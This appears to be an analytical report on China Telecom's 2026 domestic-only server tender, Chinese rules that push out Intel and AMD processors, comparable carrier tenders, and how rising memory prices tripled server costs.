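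Hygon has also continued to develop its processors without AMD's help for more than seven years. Between the C86-3G and the C86-4G, it doubled the number of cores from 32 to 64 and moved to a new type of memory. AMD had not licensed this work to it, so Hygon can do more than copy the 2016 design.

Even so, the technology is partly American in origin, and the apparent royalties suggest that some of AMD's contribution remains. No detailed public comparison shows how much of a current Hygon core comes from Zen. Kunpeng is further removed from American technology, because Huawei designed its own core for an instruction set from a British company.

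Hygon's legal right to use x86 is also uncertain. It depends on AMD's licence, AMD's majority stake in HMC and an agreement between AMD and Intel that is only partly public. If AMD gave up its stake, Intel might argue that HMC had lost its protection, though no such lawsuit is known. The risk has declined because patents usually last 20 years and the first 64-bit x86 processors appeared in 2003. An American judgment would be hard to enforce in China, so it would threaten Hygon's exports much more than its sales to China Telecom.

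Hygon's dependence on the x86 instruction set may last longer. Intel and AMD decide which instructions to add to x86, and in October 2024 they set up an advisory group with large software and computer companies to coordinate the additions. Hygon was not a founding member. If popular programs began to require the new instructions, Hygon would have to add them, perhaps without a licence, or lose the compatibility that makes its chips attractive. That shift would probably take years, because software vendors usually support old processors for a long time.

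The C86 lot replaces American suppliers but does not fully replace American technology. It would also be easier for China Telecom to return to US processors from the C86 servers than from the Kunpeng ones. If Chinese policy changed, the carrier could run the same programs on new Intel or AMD machines after some testing, whereas software it had rewritten only for Arm would have to be adapted again. The Kunpeng servers are therefore likely to be the more lasting loss for Intel and AMD.

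## The rules that push US processors out, and what Intel and AMD have lost

Intel and AMD could not compete for the June order because China Telecom required domestic technology in all 40,000 servers. No published law requires carriers to do this. China's published rules on domestic processors cover government bodies, and most of what outsiders know about the rules for state-owned companies comes from newspaper reports citing unnamed sources. The table lists the four main measures by date.

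| Measure | Date | Who must follow it | Main requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document 79 | September 2022 | State-owned companies | Replace foreign business software by 2027 | Press report |
| Server standard and approved-chip lists | December 2023 | Party and government bodies, from townships up | Buy only servers with approved CPUs and operating systems | Published text |
| Phase-out instruction | Early 2024 | The three state-owned carriers | Plan to replace foreign processors by 2027 | Press report |
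| Price preference | January 2026 | Government bodies and public institutions | Take 20% off the price of domestic products when comparing bids | Published text |

### Document 79

The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) oversees China's state-owned companies, including China Telecom's parent. In September 2022 it told state firms in finance, energy and other sectors to replace the foreign software in their IT systems by 2027, as Lin reported in the Wall Street Journal article *China Intensifies Push to ‘Delete America’ From Its Technology* (2024). The firms had to submit quarterly updates on their email, personnel and business-management software. Officials and executives could read the order but not copy it.

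A public document also has the number 79. SASAC's *Notice on the Initiative to Launch Value Creation Benchmarking Against World-Class Enterprises* (2022) asks state companies to measure their profits, debt and research spending against those of leading firms. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it and noted that it does not mention removing foreign software. Chinese agencies number their documents in several series, so two orders may both be number 79. The Journal's sources could also have got the number wrong.

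According to Lin, Document 79 concerns software, so it cannot explain a server tender by itself. Chinese stockbrokers often write that it also covers chips, but they cite no public text. The document could still help Kunpeng indirectly, because a company that replaces an Oracle database with a Chinese one that also runs on Arm loses one of its main reasons to keep Intel servers.

SASAC also promotes domestic processors more openly. In January 2026 it released a catalogue of 263 recommended innovations from central state companies, including a Phytium server CPU, according to Phytium (2026). The catalogue does not oblige anyone to buy the chip.

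### The "safe and reliable" lists

On 26 December 2023 the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, a state testing agency, issued its first list of approved processors, operating systems and databases, as Hsiao reported in *China unveiled secure list of CPU, OS, DMBS*. The list had 18 processors, according to *WSJ: China’s Telecom Carriers to Phase Out Foreign Chips*, a post on the blog of the engineering society IEEE ComSoc. None came from a foreign company (Fortune, 2024).

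A separate notice on general-purpose servers from the finance and industry ministries, 财政部、工业和信息化部 (2023), gives the list its force. Party and government bodies from township level up, and the public institutions that provide them with support services, must require servers whose CPU and operating system have passed the agency's evaluation. Other buyers under the government procurement rules, which usually include hospitals and universities, may leave the requirement out.

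Suppose the county wants 20 servers. It copies the requirement into its tender documents as essential, and each bidder signs a letter promising that its servers comply. The county may not test the machines or ask for a test report at this stage. It checks them on delivery and can hold the supplier liable if they don't comply. A company that only has Intel servers would have to make a false promise or not bid.

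The evaluators assess the developer as well as the chip, including whether the developer controls the core technology and can keep supplying and improving the product. An American company would struggle to show that it can keep supplying the product, since the US government can stop its exports. But a chip's absence from the list does not prove that it failed. Submission is voluntary, according to an anonymous source cited in a Tom's Hardware article on AI chips, and Intel may never have applied.

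In May 2024 the agency divided approved products into two levels. The higher level included Hygon's C86-4G and the Kunpeng 920 V200, which is probably the revised Kunpeng 920. China Telecom's winning bidders most likely offered these two processors in June. The C86-4G reached the higher level even though its design derives from AMD's, while a variant, the C86-4G-L, and a Zhaoxin processor were placed in the lower level. Whether a chip officially counts as "domestic" seems to depend more on who controls its supply and development than on where its design began.

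Later lists have added new products, sometimes before their makers announced them. One list included a previously unknown Huawei processor, according to Tom's Hardware's *New Huawei Kirin X90 chip revealed in state report*. In May 2026 the scheme expanded to AI accelerators, as Yicai Global reported in *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List, Naming Huawei and Alibaba*.

Government buyers dropped US chips in stages. In 2025 the central government's laptop tender still set aside 4 of its 16 lots for international platforms, according to 商傳媒's *中國政府筆電採購剔除英特爾、超微* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Two lots failed that year for lack of suitable suppliers. In 2026 each of the ten lots specified one of five Chinese processor families, with price ceilings of 6,995 to 8,599 yuan per laptop, and the government found a supplier for every lot.

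### The 2027 instruction to carriers

In April 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had told the three state-owned carriers earlier that year to phase out foreign processors by 2027. The carriers had to inspect their networks for foreign chips and draw up timetables for replacing them. Bloomberg's *China Asks Telecom Carriers to Drop Foreign Chips, WSJ Says* (2024) names China Telecom as one of them. The ministry and the two largest carriers, China Mobile and China Telecom, did not respond to the Journal's questions. The text of the instruction is not public.

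Its scope is uncertain. Bloomberg describes the target as "core networks", the systems that identify subscribers and route their calls and data, while Mobile World Live, a trade publication, writes of the carriers' networks in general. China Telecom could go on buying Intel servers for its cloud customers only if the narrower description is correct.

It is also unclear whether "by 2027" means carriers must remove every foreign processor or only stop buying them. A server usually lasts five or six years, so by about 2027 China Telecom will have retired most of the servers it bought in 2021 anyway. Servers from its 2024 tender would normally run until 2029 or 2030. About 50,700 servers in that tender were outside the G series, and many probably have US processors. Removing them all by the end of 2027 would mean scrapping servers only about three years old. China Telecom could instead move them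 to less sensitive work, if the instruction allows it.

### The 20% price preference

China's Government Procurement Law has long told public bodies to buy domestic goods, but it did not define them clearly. The State Council's *关于在政府采购中实施本国产品标准及相关政策的通知* (2025), a notice from the cabinet's general office, now does. Since 1 January 2026, a buyer that receives bids for both domestic and other products has had to take 20% off the domestic prices before comparing them. A domestic bid D beats another bid F on price if

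0.8 × D < F, or D < 1.25 × F.

A domestic server can therefore cost almost 25% more than its rival and still win on price. The buyer pays the full bid, because the deduction applies only when bids are compared.

The preference does little to keep out Intel and AMD for now. The notice has three tests for a domestic product: where it is made, how much of its component cost comes from China, and, for certain products, where its key parts are made. The finance ministry has five years to set the second and third tests for each type of product. Until it sets them for servers, a server only has to pass the first. Repackaging or relabelling an imported machine does not count as production, but assembling components into a new product does. If Lenovo builds a server in China with two Intel processors, the server gets the same 20% deduction as a Kunpeng machine.

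The component tests could change that, but slowly. If the ministry set them for servers at the end of 2030 and allowed the longest transition period, five years, they would not take full effect until the end of 2035. Even then, an Intel processor might count as a Chinese component. Intel assembles and tests chips in Chengdu, and in October 2024 it announced it would expand the plant to handle server processors. Under the notice, assembly counts as production when it creates a new product with a new name and use. It is unclear whether putting imported silicon into a chip package qualifies.

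Shanghai's finance bureau, in its rules for applying the notice (2026), requires the deduction even in tenders that exclude imported goods, because a product made in China can still fail the new standard.

### Which rule explains the June tender

The approved lists and the price preference do not bind China Telecom directly. The Government Procurement Law covers state bodies, public institutions and other organisations that spend public funds. China Telecom is a company that earns its own revenue, and it buys servers under the separate tendering law and the industry ministry's template for carriers.

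The distinction matters because state companies spend far more than government bodies. Government procurement has exceeded 3 trillion yuan a year since 2016, according to Mizuho Bank's *中国政府調達市場の最新動向* (2026). Lin puts the whole state sector's spending in 2022 at more than 48 trillion yuan.

The 2024 instruction is the most likely reason the tender is open only to domestic equipment. It concerns processors, it applies to China Telecom by name, and its deadline falls within the two years the order covers. If the press reports are right, the ministry's instruction conflicts with its own template, which bans specifying origin.

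But China Telecom had started switching before the instruction. Domestic-technology servers already made up about a fifth of its main tender in 2020, so the instruction and the pressure on state companies to change their software probably sped up an existing policy.

The approved lists may also have affected the order indirectly. China Telecom needed a definition of a domestic processor, and an official list is the obvious one to use. The company also rents cloud servers to government offices, which may ask for the same approved chips they would have to buy for themselves. China Telecom has not confirmed either influence.

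### Security, supply and the charge of protectionism

In their published notices, the finance and industry ministries justify the server standard on the grounds of fair competition and a healthy industry, and refer to security only with the words "safe and reliable". Lin traces the wider campaign partly to 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that American authorities had hacked Chinese phone communications, universities and companies.

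No public evidence shows a deliberate back door in Intel's or AMD's server processors. Supporters of the Chinese policy can reply that buyers cannot rule one out, because a modern processor has billions of transistors and runs its own hidden software. China Telecom cannot fully inspect a Kunpeng processor either, but the Chinese government has power over Huawei, while the US government has power over Intel and AMD.

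The supply argument has much stronger evidence. In April 2018 the United States barred American companies from supplying ZTE, and within weeks ZTE stopped its main operations. The ban ended in July after ZTE agreed to pay a large penalty. This episode gives Chinese carriers good reason not to depend entirely on American processors.

Domestic processors reduce that risk but don't remove it. US export controls limit Huawei's chipmaking, and The Next Web notes that US policy could also affect Arm. But a new export ban on Intel processors could stop deliveries immediately, whereas Huawei has already found a way to keep making Kunpeng chips under the controls.

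Foreign companies and governments object that the rules are protectionist. In response, the State Council's notice tells buyers not to specify brands or treat bidders differently because of their investors' nationality. The finance and industry ministries' guidance on the notice (2025) threatens penalties for buyers who do either. China Briefing's *New Procurement Rules Favor “Made in China”*, written for foreign investors, expects that companies that manufacture abroad will face difficulties but that the market will become more transparent.

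This reply works for the price preference, from which a foreign-owned factory in China can benefit. It is much less convincing for the approved lists, since moving production to China does not help if the evaluators never approve a foreign chip. It does not address the complaint about the carriers. When China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, it promised that its state-owned companies would buy on commercial grounds. It also promised that the government would not influence the origin of the goods they bought, except as the organisation's rules allow. A secret order to drop foreign processors is hard to reconcile with that promise, although China could invoke the exception for national security.

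Chinese officials can also point to the American ban on Huawei and ZTE equipment in US networks, which rests on the same kind of security argument. The ban makes the American complaint less persuasive, though the Chinese rules are still protectionist.

### The cost to China Telecom

The price preference gives a rough idea of how much extra officials are willing to pay. Suppose China Telecom paid 25% more for its domestic servers than for comparable American ones. The June order comes to about 10.14 billion yuan before tax, so the premium would be

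10.14 billion − 10.14 billion ÷ 1.25 ≈ 2.03 billion yuan.

China Telecom spent 32.4 billion yuan on capital investment in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the premium would be about 2% of its capital spending over 18 months. The real premium is unknown, and there may not be one after the rise in processor prices in 2026. The premium excludes the cost of moving software and running extra machines.

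Lin's sources told her that some state companies have been slow to replace the foreign products their core business depends on, because they doubt that domestic ones are stable and fast enough. One official recalled that in 2016 a computer with the Chinese operating system KylinOS took a whole day to open and close a spreadsheet. He compared a recent version to Windows 7, which Microsoft released in 2009. According to IEEE ComSoc, the people who told the Journal about the instruction to the carriers said that domestic processors had also become better and more stable.

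Supporters see guaranteed demand as the way to close the remaining gap. Software improves through constant user feedback, Han Lin of the Asia Group, a business consultancy, told the Journal. This is reasonable, since few programmers would have adapted their software to Kunpeng without buyers such as China Telecom. But guaranteed sales also weaken the pressure to improve. Purchases by companies that can choose freely are the best test of Kunpeng. The retailer JD.com has ordered Kunpeng supernodes, which is a good sign for Huawei, but many private Chinese companies are still competing for Intel and AMD processors.

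### Intel's and AMD's revenue from China

These figures for China come from the two companies' annual reports, and AMD's include Hong Kong. Percentages are shares of each company's total revenue.

| Year | Intel | AMD | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $20.3 billion (26%) | $2.3 billion (24%) | $22.6 billion |
| 2021 | $21.1 billion (27%) | $4.1 billion (25%) | $25.2 billion |
| 2022 | $17.1 billion (27%) | $5.2 billion (22%) | $22.3 billion |
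| 2023 | $14.9 billion (27%) | $3.4 billion (15%) | $18.3 billion |
| 2024 | $15.5 billion (29%) | $6.2 billion (24%) | $21.8 billion |

Intel's revenue from China fell by 30% between 2021 and 2023. Demand for computers had dropped worldwide after the pandemic, and Intel's revenue from the rest of the world fell by about 32%, so Chinese policy was probably not the main cause.

The approved lists and the reported instruction to carriers were both in force for most or all of 2024. That year, revenue from China rose by about 5% at Intel and 82% at AMD, although Intel's total revenue fell slightly. The two companies might have earned more without the rules, but any loss was too small, or came too slowly, to outweigh growth in the rest of their business in China. The table ends too early to show the effect of the price preference or the June order.

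These totals are a rough measure of server sales. They include processors for PCs, some of which are exported because foreign brands have many of their computers made in China. AMD's increase in 2024 may also be partly due to the MI308, an AI accelerator that it sold in China until the US began to require a licence in April 2025.

American server makers lost business in China much earlier than the chip companies did. Hewlett Packard Enterprise earned 14.1% of its revenue in China in 2018 and 4% in 2023, according to estimates that Lin cites. Chinese companies such as Inspur took over much of the market but mostly kept using Intel processors, so Intel could sell them the chips that American server makers no longer bought.

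Some public buyers then began to replace the processors too. In 2018 the customs office in Ningbo, a port city in eastern China, stated a preference for servers from brands such as Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise with Intel's Xeon processors. Five years later it asked for Chinese servers with Huawei chips. Intel cannot make up for such a loss by selling to another server maker.

### The order compared with the Chinese market

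Widely quoted estimates put server sales in China at about 4.5 million in 2023. China Telecom's 40,000 machines equal 0.9% of that. If the branches spread their orders over 18 months, they will buy about 26,700 servers a year, or 0.6% of the 2023 total.

The order is also a small part of the xinchuang programme. The Next Web cites a forecast that China will spend 788.95 billion yuan on xinchuang hardware in 2026. China Telecom's whole budget ceiling, which covers more than one year, is about 1.5% of that.

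To estimate Intel's and AMD's lost sales, assume two processors per server and an average price of $2,000 each:

40,000 × 2 × $2,000 = $160 million.

Over 18 months, the loss is about $107 million a year, or 0.5% of the two companies' combined revenue from China in 2024. If the average price were $4,000, it would be about 1%. These figures overstate the change since 2024, because China Telecom was already buying mostly domestic machines. If American processors would otherwise have kept the third of the order that was outside the G series in 2024, the new loss is closer to $52 million in total. AMD may get back a few million dollars in royalties from Hygon.

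The market as a whole is harder to measure. The research firm TrendForce expected Intel to have 71% of the worldwide server CPU market in 2024 and AMD 23%, but it gave no figures for China. A rough estimate for China can start from the 4.5 million servers, which would need about 9 million processors. The Huawei-affiliated paper on search software puts Kunpeng's yearly capacity at hundreds of thousands, which implies between 200,000 and 900,000. If 70% of Hygon's 2024 revenue of 9.2 billion yuan came from CPUs, at an average of 5,000 to 10,000 yuan each, it sold between 640,000 and 1.29 million.

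Together the two companies would then have about 9% to 24% of the market. That would leave Intel and AMD with about three quarters to nine tenths, minus a small share for Phytium and the chips that cloud companies design for themselves. The estimate combines figures from different years and assumes Huawei sells all the processors it can make, but it is good enough to show that US processors were still in most new Chinese servers around 2024, even as they were disappearing from the carriers' orders.

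### The 2026 shortage of server processors

In 2026 Intel and AMD's main problem in China was that they had too few processors to sell. Reuters reported in February that Intel had warned some Chinese customers to expect waits of up to six months. By July both companies were signing longer-term purchase commitments with Chinese server customers as prices surged, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Intel, AMD sign long-term server CPU deals with Chinese clients* (2026). TechNode's *Intel and AMD sign longer-term server CPU deals with Chinese customers* (2026) describes the same deals.

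The customers include cloud and internet companies, according to *Server CPUs are AI boom's next scarce commodity* (Hsiao, 2026). These companies are mostly private, so the rules for government bodies and carriers do not bind them. AI has increased their need for CPUs. When an AI agent searches a database or runs a program, a CPU does much of the work, and The Next Web cites a broker's report that Chinese AI systems increasingly combine accelerators with CPUs.

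The shortage makes revenue a poor guide to the effect of the rules. If prices rise by 20% while the number of processors sold falls by 15%, revenue still goes up:

1.20 × 0.85 = 1.02.

Intel could therefore report higher sales in China while losing the carriers completely. If it sold fewer processors there because its factories could not make enough, a reader might wrongly blame Chinese policy. Some private buyers may also have chosen Hygon or Kunpeng because they could not get Intel processors in time, and those sales would be weak evidence of the rules' effect. Readers could separate these causes only if Intel and AMD published how many server processors they sell in China to state customers and how many to private ones.

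The shortage does not explain why China Telecom bought only domestic servers in June. The company had set up the G series well before the shortage. It also excluded American processors in advance, whereas a company worried about prices or delays would normally let both kinds compete and choose the better offer.

While processors are scarce, Intel and AMD can sell the ones China Telecom does not want to other customers, possibly at a higher price, so the June order may cost them almost nothing at first. They will feel the loss when supply recovers and they need the carriers' business again, by which time China Telecom will have moved more of its software to Arm.

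## The same shift in other carrier orders, 2024 to 2026

China Telecom's June order followed a larger tender of its own in 2024 and one by China Unicom in 2025, and overlapped with another by China Mobile. Servers with domestic processors made up most of each of those three tenders, but at least one still included Intel servers. The price of a server roughly tripled between the autumn of 2025 and the summer of 2026. Much of the increase probably went to memory makers, so Huawei's share of the money from the June order is likely to be smaller.

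### China Telecom, 2024 to 2025

In October 2024 China Telecom published the winning candidates for about 156,000 servers, nearly four times as many as in June 2026. The G series made up 67.5% of them, according to the tender notice, which 神州鲲泰 cites. Only Huang reports the split by processor, with 45% Arm (about 70,200 servers) and 8.7% C86, so it has weaker support.

Huang also gives the usual figure for the order's value, 17.7 billion yuan. It is the sum of the highest bid in each lot, including value-added tax, and not a budget ceiling. China Telecom should pay less, because some winners bid below the highest price. The average was therefore at most

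17.7 billion ÷ 156,000 ≈ 113,000 yuan per server,

or about 100,000 yuan before tax.

Even this average is too high for an ordinary server, because the tender included AI servers. Digital China bid 2.29 billion yuan for a lot that was probably mostly AI servers. Without that lot, the average falls to roughly 100,000 yuan per server, including tax.

A person in the server industry told Huang that Huawei had the largest share among the winning companies. That count included xFusion, which also makes Intel servers and which Huawei had sold three years earlier. xFusion and its subsidiary Kunlun Technology jointly won places in six lots, so counting all their business as Huawei's would greatly exaggerate its share. The June 2026 headlines about a "Huawei camp" were better supported, since all the Arm winners had ties to Kunpeng and the tender excluded Intel.

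### China Unicom, 2025

China Unicom, the smallest of the three carriers, sought 87,000 servers in 2025, according to The Next Web. It divided the 7.96 billion yuan order among 11 manufacturers (Peng, 2025, *Chinese Chipmakers Win Big as China Unicom, ICBC Award USD1.5 Billion*). One lot of about 895 million yuan was for servers with Intel processors. The other winners offered Chinese chips.

Intel servers therefore made up about 11% of the order by value. If each cost the same as the other servers, China Unicom planned to buy about 9,800 of them. With two processors per server at $2,000 per processor, Intel would earn about $39 million.

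China Unicom awarded this small lot more than a year after the ministry reportedly told carriers to phase out foreign processors by 2027, so the instruction evidently did not immediately stop all new purchases. China Unicom may have needed Intel servers for software it could not yet move, or planned to use them in systems the instruction did not cover.

Peng does not name the 11 winners or give the split between Kunpeng and Hygon. A manager at a large supplier of Kunpeng servers told Peng that Kunpeng had around 70% of the domestic server chip market and Hygon around 30%. These shares total 100% without Intel or AMD, so they must cover only Chinese-made chips. If China Unicom's order split the same way, it would include about 5 billion yuan of Kunpeng servers and 2.1 billion yuan of Hygon servers. This estimate is weak because one carrier's needs can differ from the national average and the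 manager had an interest in Kunpeng's success.

The same manager said that the company's sales to carriers had grown from nothing to 6 billion yuan in four years, and that its sales to financial institutions had also reached 6 billion. However, the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China placed a 3 billion yuan server order at about the same time, all of it for Inspur machines with Hygon processors rather than Kunpeng.

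### China Mobile, 2026 to 2027

China Mobile's tender is the closest match to the June order in date and price. It covers about 62,900 servers in 11 lots, and 40,896 of the servers, or 65.01%, are Arm machines. That share is lower than the 70% China Telecom reached in June, although C114 in July called it the highest in any single purchase by a Chinese carrier. Another 33.09% are x86 servers, according to 快科技's *177亿元！中国移动PC服务器集采落定* (2026), and 1,000 machines use other designs.

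The table groups C114's estimates of the winning bids by the kind of server each company probably supplied.

| Probable type | Company | Winning bids (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | Huakun Zhenyu | 2.28 |
| Arm | Changjiang Computing | 1.90 |
| Arm | Kunlun Technology | 1.77 |
| Arm | iSoftStone Computer (软通计算机) | 1.55 |
| Arm | Powerleader | 1.25 |
| Arm | Digital China | 1.19 |
| Arm | Huaqi Zhihui (华启智慧) | 0.93 |
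| Mostly x86 | ZTE | 2.02 |
| Mostly x86 | Inspur | 1.92 |
| Mostly x86 | H3C | 1.80 |
| Mostly x86 | Lenovo | 0.88 |
| Various | Four smaller winners | 0.26 |

A contract announcement by Digital China supports this grouping. According to 华尔街见闻's *神州数码：中标中国移动PC服务器项目，合计109.4亿元*, the company bid 10.94 billion yuan in total for four Arm lots and won between 8.77% and 20% of each. The first seven companies in the table together won 10.86 billion yuan, almost exactly what the four lots should be worth, so these companies probably supply nearly all the Arm servers. Arm servers make up about 61% of the order by value.

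The announcement also settles whether C114's amounts include tax. Digital China's framework contract has an upper limit of 1.341 billion yuan with tax, and

1.341 billion ÷ 1.13 ≈ 1.187 billion yuan,

which is C114's figure for the company. The total of 17.7 billion yuan therefore excludes tax. It matches the figure for China Telecom's 2024 tender only by coincidence, since that one includes tax and counts the highest bids.

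Digital China can supply at most 4,319 servers under the contract, which runs until 1 July 2027. If all 4,319 are bought, each would cost about 310,000 yuan with tax. This is 7% more than the average price in China Telecom's Arm lot, so the June prices were not unusual for the season.

### The processors in China Mobile's x86 lots

Published reports do not identify the processors in China Mobile's roughly 20,800 x86 servers, which could be from Hygon, Intel or AMD. If all were from Intel or AMD, a third of the largest carrier order of 2026 would still depend on US suppliers.

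An older tender suggests that many of the servers labelled "x86" are Hygon machines. In February 2024 China Mobile sought 264,500 servers, 8,000 of them in a separate notice. It labelled 76,648 of the rest as Arm and 44,811 as x86, and gave about 135,000 neither label. 翟 and 傅 (2024), analysts at a Chinese brokerage, noted that the two labelled groups made up 47.34% of the servers outside the separate notice, close to the domestic share in China Mobile's previous purchases. This comparison makes sense only if "x86" mostly meant Hygon, with Intel and AMD machines in the unlabelled lots. 缪 (2024), in *移动超 25 万台 PC 服务器集采开启，国产化率或再提升*, also expected a higher domestic share.

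But China Mobile may have changed its labels. In 2026 almost every server is labelled Arm or x86, and the unlabelled group has nearly disappeared. Either China Mobile stopped buying the servers that used to be in that group, or it now counts some of them in the x86 lots.

A later tender's wording can support either reading. In July 2026 China Mobile sought another 23,062 servers, all on Arm or x86 platforms that were "self-controlled" (自主可控), which in practice means they use Chinese processors. The company therefore wanted domestic x86 machines that summer. But reports on the main tender use only the term "x86", which could mean that tender had looser requirements.

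The winning bidders and prices do not establish whether China Mobile's x86 servers use Hygon or Intel processors. ZTE, H3C, Inspur and Lenovo won its main x86 lot and also took the first four places in China Telecom's C86 lot, but all four sell both Hygon and Intel servers. China Mobile's non-Arm servers cost about 312,000 yuan each before tax, 18% more than its Arm servers, while China Telecom's C86 servers were slightly cheaper than its Arm servers. A different processor could explain this difference, but so could more memory or larger drives.

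Hygon probably supplies most of the x86 processors. China Mobile has long used Hygon's chips, which were in nearly 60,000 (20.85%) of the 286,900 servers it bought through its 2021–22 tenders. China Mobile's framework contracts also run into 2027, the reported deadline for removing foreign processors. If some of the new servers use Intel or AMD chips, the public-cloud lot is a likely place for them, because many cloud customers bring x86 software. That lot makes up about 6% of the tender by value.

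China Mobile also issued a tender for AI equipment in the "CUDA ecosystem", worth over 1.7 billion yuan with tax, according to C114. CUDA is Nvidia's software platform, but the label is poor evidence that China Mobile bought from Nvidia. Several Chinese chips can run software adapted from CUDA, and press reports in 2025 linked the purchase to Baidu's Kunlun chips.

### The four orders compared

| | China Telecom, 2024–25 | China Unicom, 2025 | China Mobile, 2026–27 | China Telecom, June 2026 |
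|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 156,000 | 87,000 | 62,900 | 40,000 |
| Value (yuan) | At most 17.7 billion, with tax | 7.96 billion, tax basis unclear | 17.7 billion, before tax | 11.46 billion, probably with tax |
| Average before tax (yuan) | At most 100,000 | 81,000 to 91,000 | 281,000 | 254,000 |
| Arm | 45% | Not public | 65% | 70% |
| C86 | 8.7% | Not public | Probably most of the 33% that is x86 | 30% |
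| Other x86 | Probably up to 32.5% | About 11% by value, all Intel | Unknown | None |

The 32.5% for China Telecom in 2024 covers all machines outside the G series, some of which may not have Intel or AMD processors. The column does not add up to 100% because the table leaves out G-series machines that were neither Arm nor C86.

Domestic shares have risen unevenly. The next table gives them by number of servers, except for China Unicom.

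| Tender | China Telecom | China Mobile | China Unicom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 19.9% | | |
| 2021 | 26.7% | 49.05% (2021–22) | |
| 2022–23 | About 27% | | |
| 2024 | 67.5% | Probably about 47% | |
| 2025 | | | About 89% by value |
| 2026 | 100% | At least 65% | |

In 2020 Intel's Xeon processors were in 79.4% of China Telecom's servers, according to Tom's Hardware, citing the Chinese newspaper Global Times. China Mobile switched earlier. 翟 and 傅 found that by 2021–22 about half its new servers were domestic, with Kunpeng alone accounting for 28.20%. China Telecom's share was still about a quarter then, and stayed there until it jumped in 2024. The three carriers moved at different speeds, which suggests that each had some freedom over timing even though the government pushed them all in the same direction.

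The percentages rose, but the number of Arm servers fell. China Telecom planned to buy about 70,200 Arm servers in 2024 but only 28,000 in 2026. At two processors per server, its demand for Arm chips fell from about 140,000 to 56,000. China Mobile's 2021–22 purchases included about 80,900 Kunpeng servers, roughly twice as many as all the Arm servers in its 2026 tender.

The newer Kunpeng processors have more cores, so computing power fell less than the number of servers did. In their latest orders, the carriers are spending more per server and buying a smaller share with Intel or AMD processors, but the orders don't show that Huawei is selling them more chips than before.

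### Why a server costs about three times as much

In 2020, H3C won an order from China Mobile for more than 33,600 servers at 1.865 billion yuan, or about 55,500 yuan each (H3C, 2020). By 2024 and 2025, carriers paid 80,000 to 100,000 yuan per server before tax, a rise of roughly 8% to 16% a year. Better processors, more memory and larger drives can easily account for the increase.

The jump to over 250,000 yuan in 2026 is too sudden to be part of it. China Unicom's order dates from about nine months before the June tender, and carriers seldom triple the specification of an ordinary server in that time, although each carrier buys a different mix of machines.

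A premium for Chinese processors cannot explain the jump either. Nearly 90% of China Unicom's order went to domestic machines, and the average price was still below 92,000 yuan. Companies outside the state sector also faced higher hardware costs. On 18 March 2026 Alibaba raised prices for AI computing and storage on its cloud by up to 34%, according to a news digest from 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心 (2026), a Chinese research centre for industrial security. Baidu raised its prices the same day, citing the cost of core hardware.

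Memory is the most obvious possible cause. AI data centres need huge amounts of it, and manufacturers shifted production towards the type of memory that AI accelerators use, which left less for ordinary servers. The research firm Counterpoint estimated that a 64-gigabyte server memory module cost $255 in the third quarter of 2025 and $450 in the fourth, and it expected $700 by March 2026. In October DIGITIMES (2026) reported expectations that prices would keep rising into 2027.

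China Mobile's July tender for 23,062 servers without memory provides a test of this explanation. The winning companies will take used DDR4 modules out of China Mobile's old servers, test them and install them in the new machines. They must also transport and track the modules and provide maintenance. This extra work suggests that new memory is expensive.

The results of China Mobile's PC server tender came out on 28 August, and the total budget was about 3.5 billion yuan before tax (快科技, *35亿元大单落定！中国移动2.3万台PC服务器采购开标*, 2026). The average in the table below is the sum of the winners' amounts divided by the number of servers.

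| Lot | Servers | Winners and shares | Average per server before tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | 9,939 | Powerleader 50%, iSoftStone 27%, Digital China 23% | 134,000 yuan |
| x86 | 8,103 | UNIS Huashan (紫光华山) 55%, Inspur 45% | 130,000 yuan |
| Arm or x86 | 5,020 | Powerleader 70%, UNIS Huashan 30% | 203,000 yuan |

The last average looks unreliable. 快科技 reports the same 634 million yuan for Powerleader in the first and third lots, even though the shares and quantities differ. If the third-lot figure is correct, UNIS Huashan's full quote was 42% higher than Powerleader's. Someone may have copied the number into the wrong place. The other two lots are more consistent and together average about 132,000 yuan.

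A complete server in China Mobile's main tender costs 281,000 yuan before tax. If the machines are otherwise alike, memory accounts for the difference of 149,000 yuan. By comparison, if a 2024 server had 8 to 16 modules at Counterpoint's pre-surge price of $255 each, its memory cost about 14,000 to 28,000 yuan.

| Yuan per server, before tax | 2024 | 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 14,000 to 28,000 | 149,000 | 121,000 to 135,000 |
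| Everything else | 72,000 to 86,000 | 132,000 | 46,000 to 60,000 |
| Complete server | 100,000 | 281,000 | 181,000 |

On these assumptions, memory accounts for about two thirds to three quarters of the increase. It cannot account for all of it, because China Mobile's servers without memory cost more than China Telecom's complete servers did two years earlier. The rest could come from more expensive solid-state drives, more powerful processors and the work of reusing old modules.

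The calculation probably overstates how much memory contributes to the price difference. DDR4 modules do not fit machines designed for DDR5, so the July tender needs processors that support DDR4. These are likely to be cheaper than the processors in the main tender, which would explain part of the 149,000 yuan. Testing and installing the used modules has the opposite effect, because it raises the price of the servers without new memory.

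The carriers may have ordered more memory per server as well as paying more for each gigabyte. At the exchange rate used in the June headlines, 149,000 yuan is about $21,900. That would buy 31 modules at $700 each, or almost two terabytes, and 22 modules if the price had reached $1,000. Many ordinary servers have half a terabyte or one terabyte.

Memory for a server with 16 modules would have cost about 28,000 yuan at the old price and 76,000 yuan at $700 per module. That difference of 48,000 yuan is a little over a quarter of the total increase. At $1,000 per module, the difference is 81,000 yuan, or 45% of the total increase. Higher memory prices are probably the largest single cause, but higher specifications must have contributed unless memory prices rose far beyond Counterpoint's forecast.

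### What dearer memory means for Huawei and its partners

If memory accounts for 149,000 of a server's 281,000 yuan, it makes up 53% of the price. At xFusion's 2025 gross margin, a partner would spend 91.42 yuan per 100 yuan of sales. Memory would take 53 yuan of that, leaving only 38 yuan, or 42% of the partner's costs, for Huawei's parts and everything else.

Huawei could then receive at most about 2.8 billion yuan before tax from China Telecom's Arm lot, below the 4.6 billion at the top of the earlier range. The lower estimate of 1.9 billion is still possible. This limit assumes that China Telecom's servers resemble China Mobile's and that partners buy their memory from other companies. If memory accounts for only a quarter of the price, the earlier range still applies.

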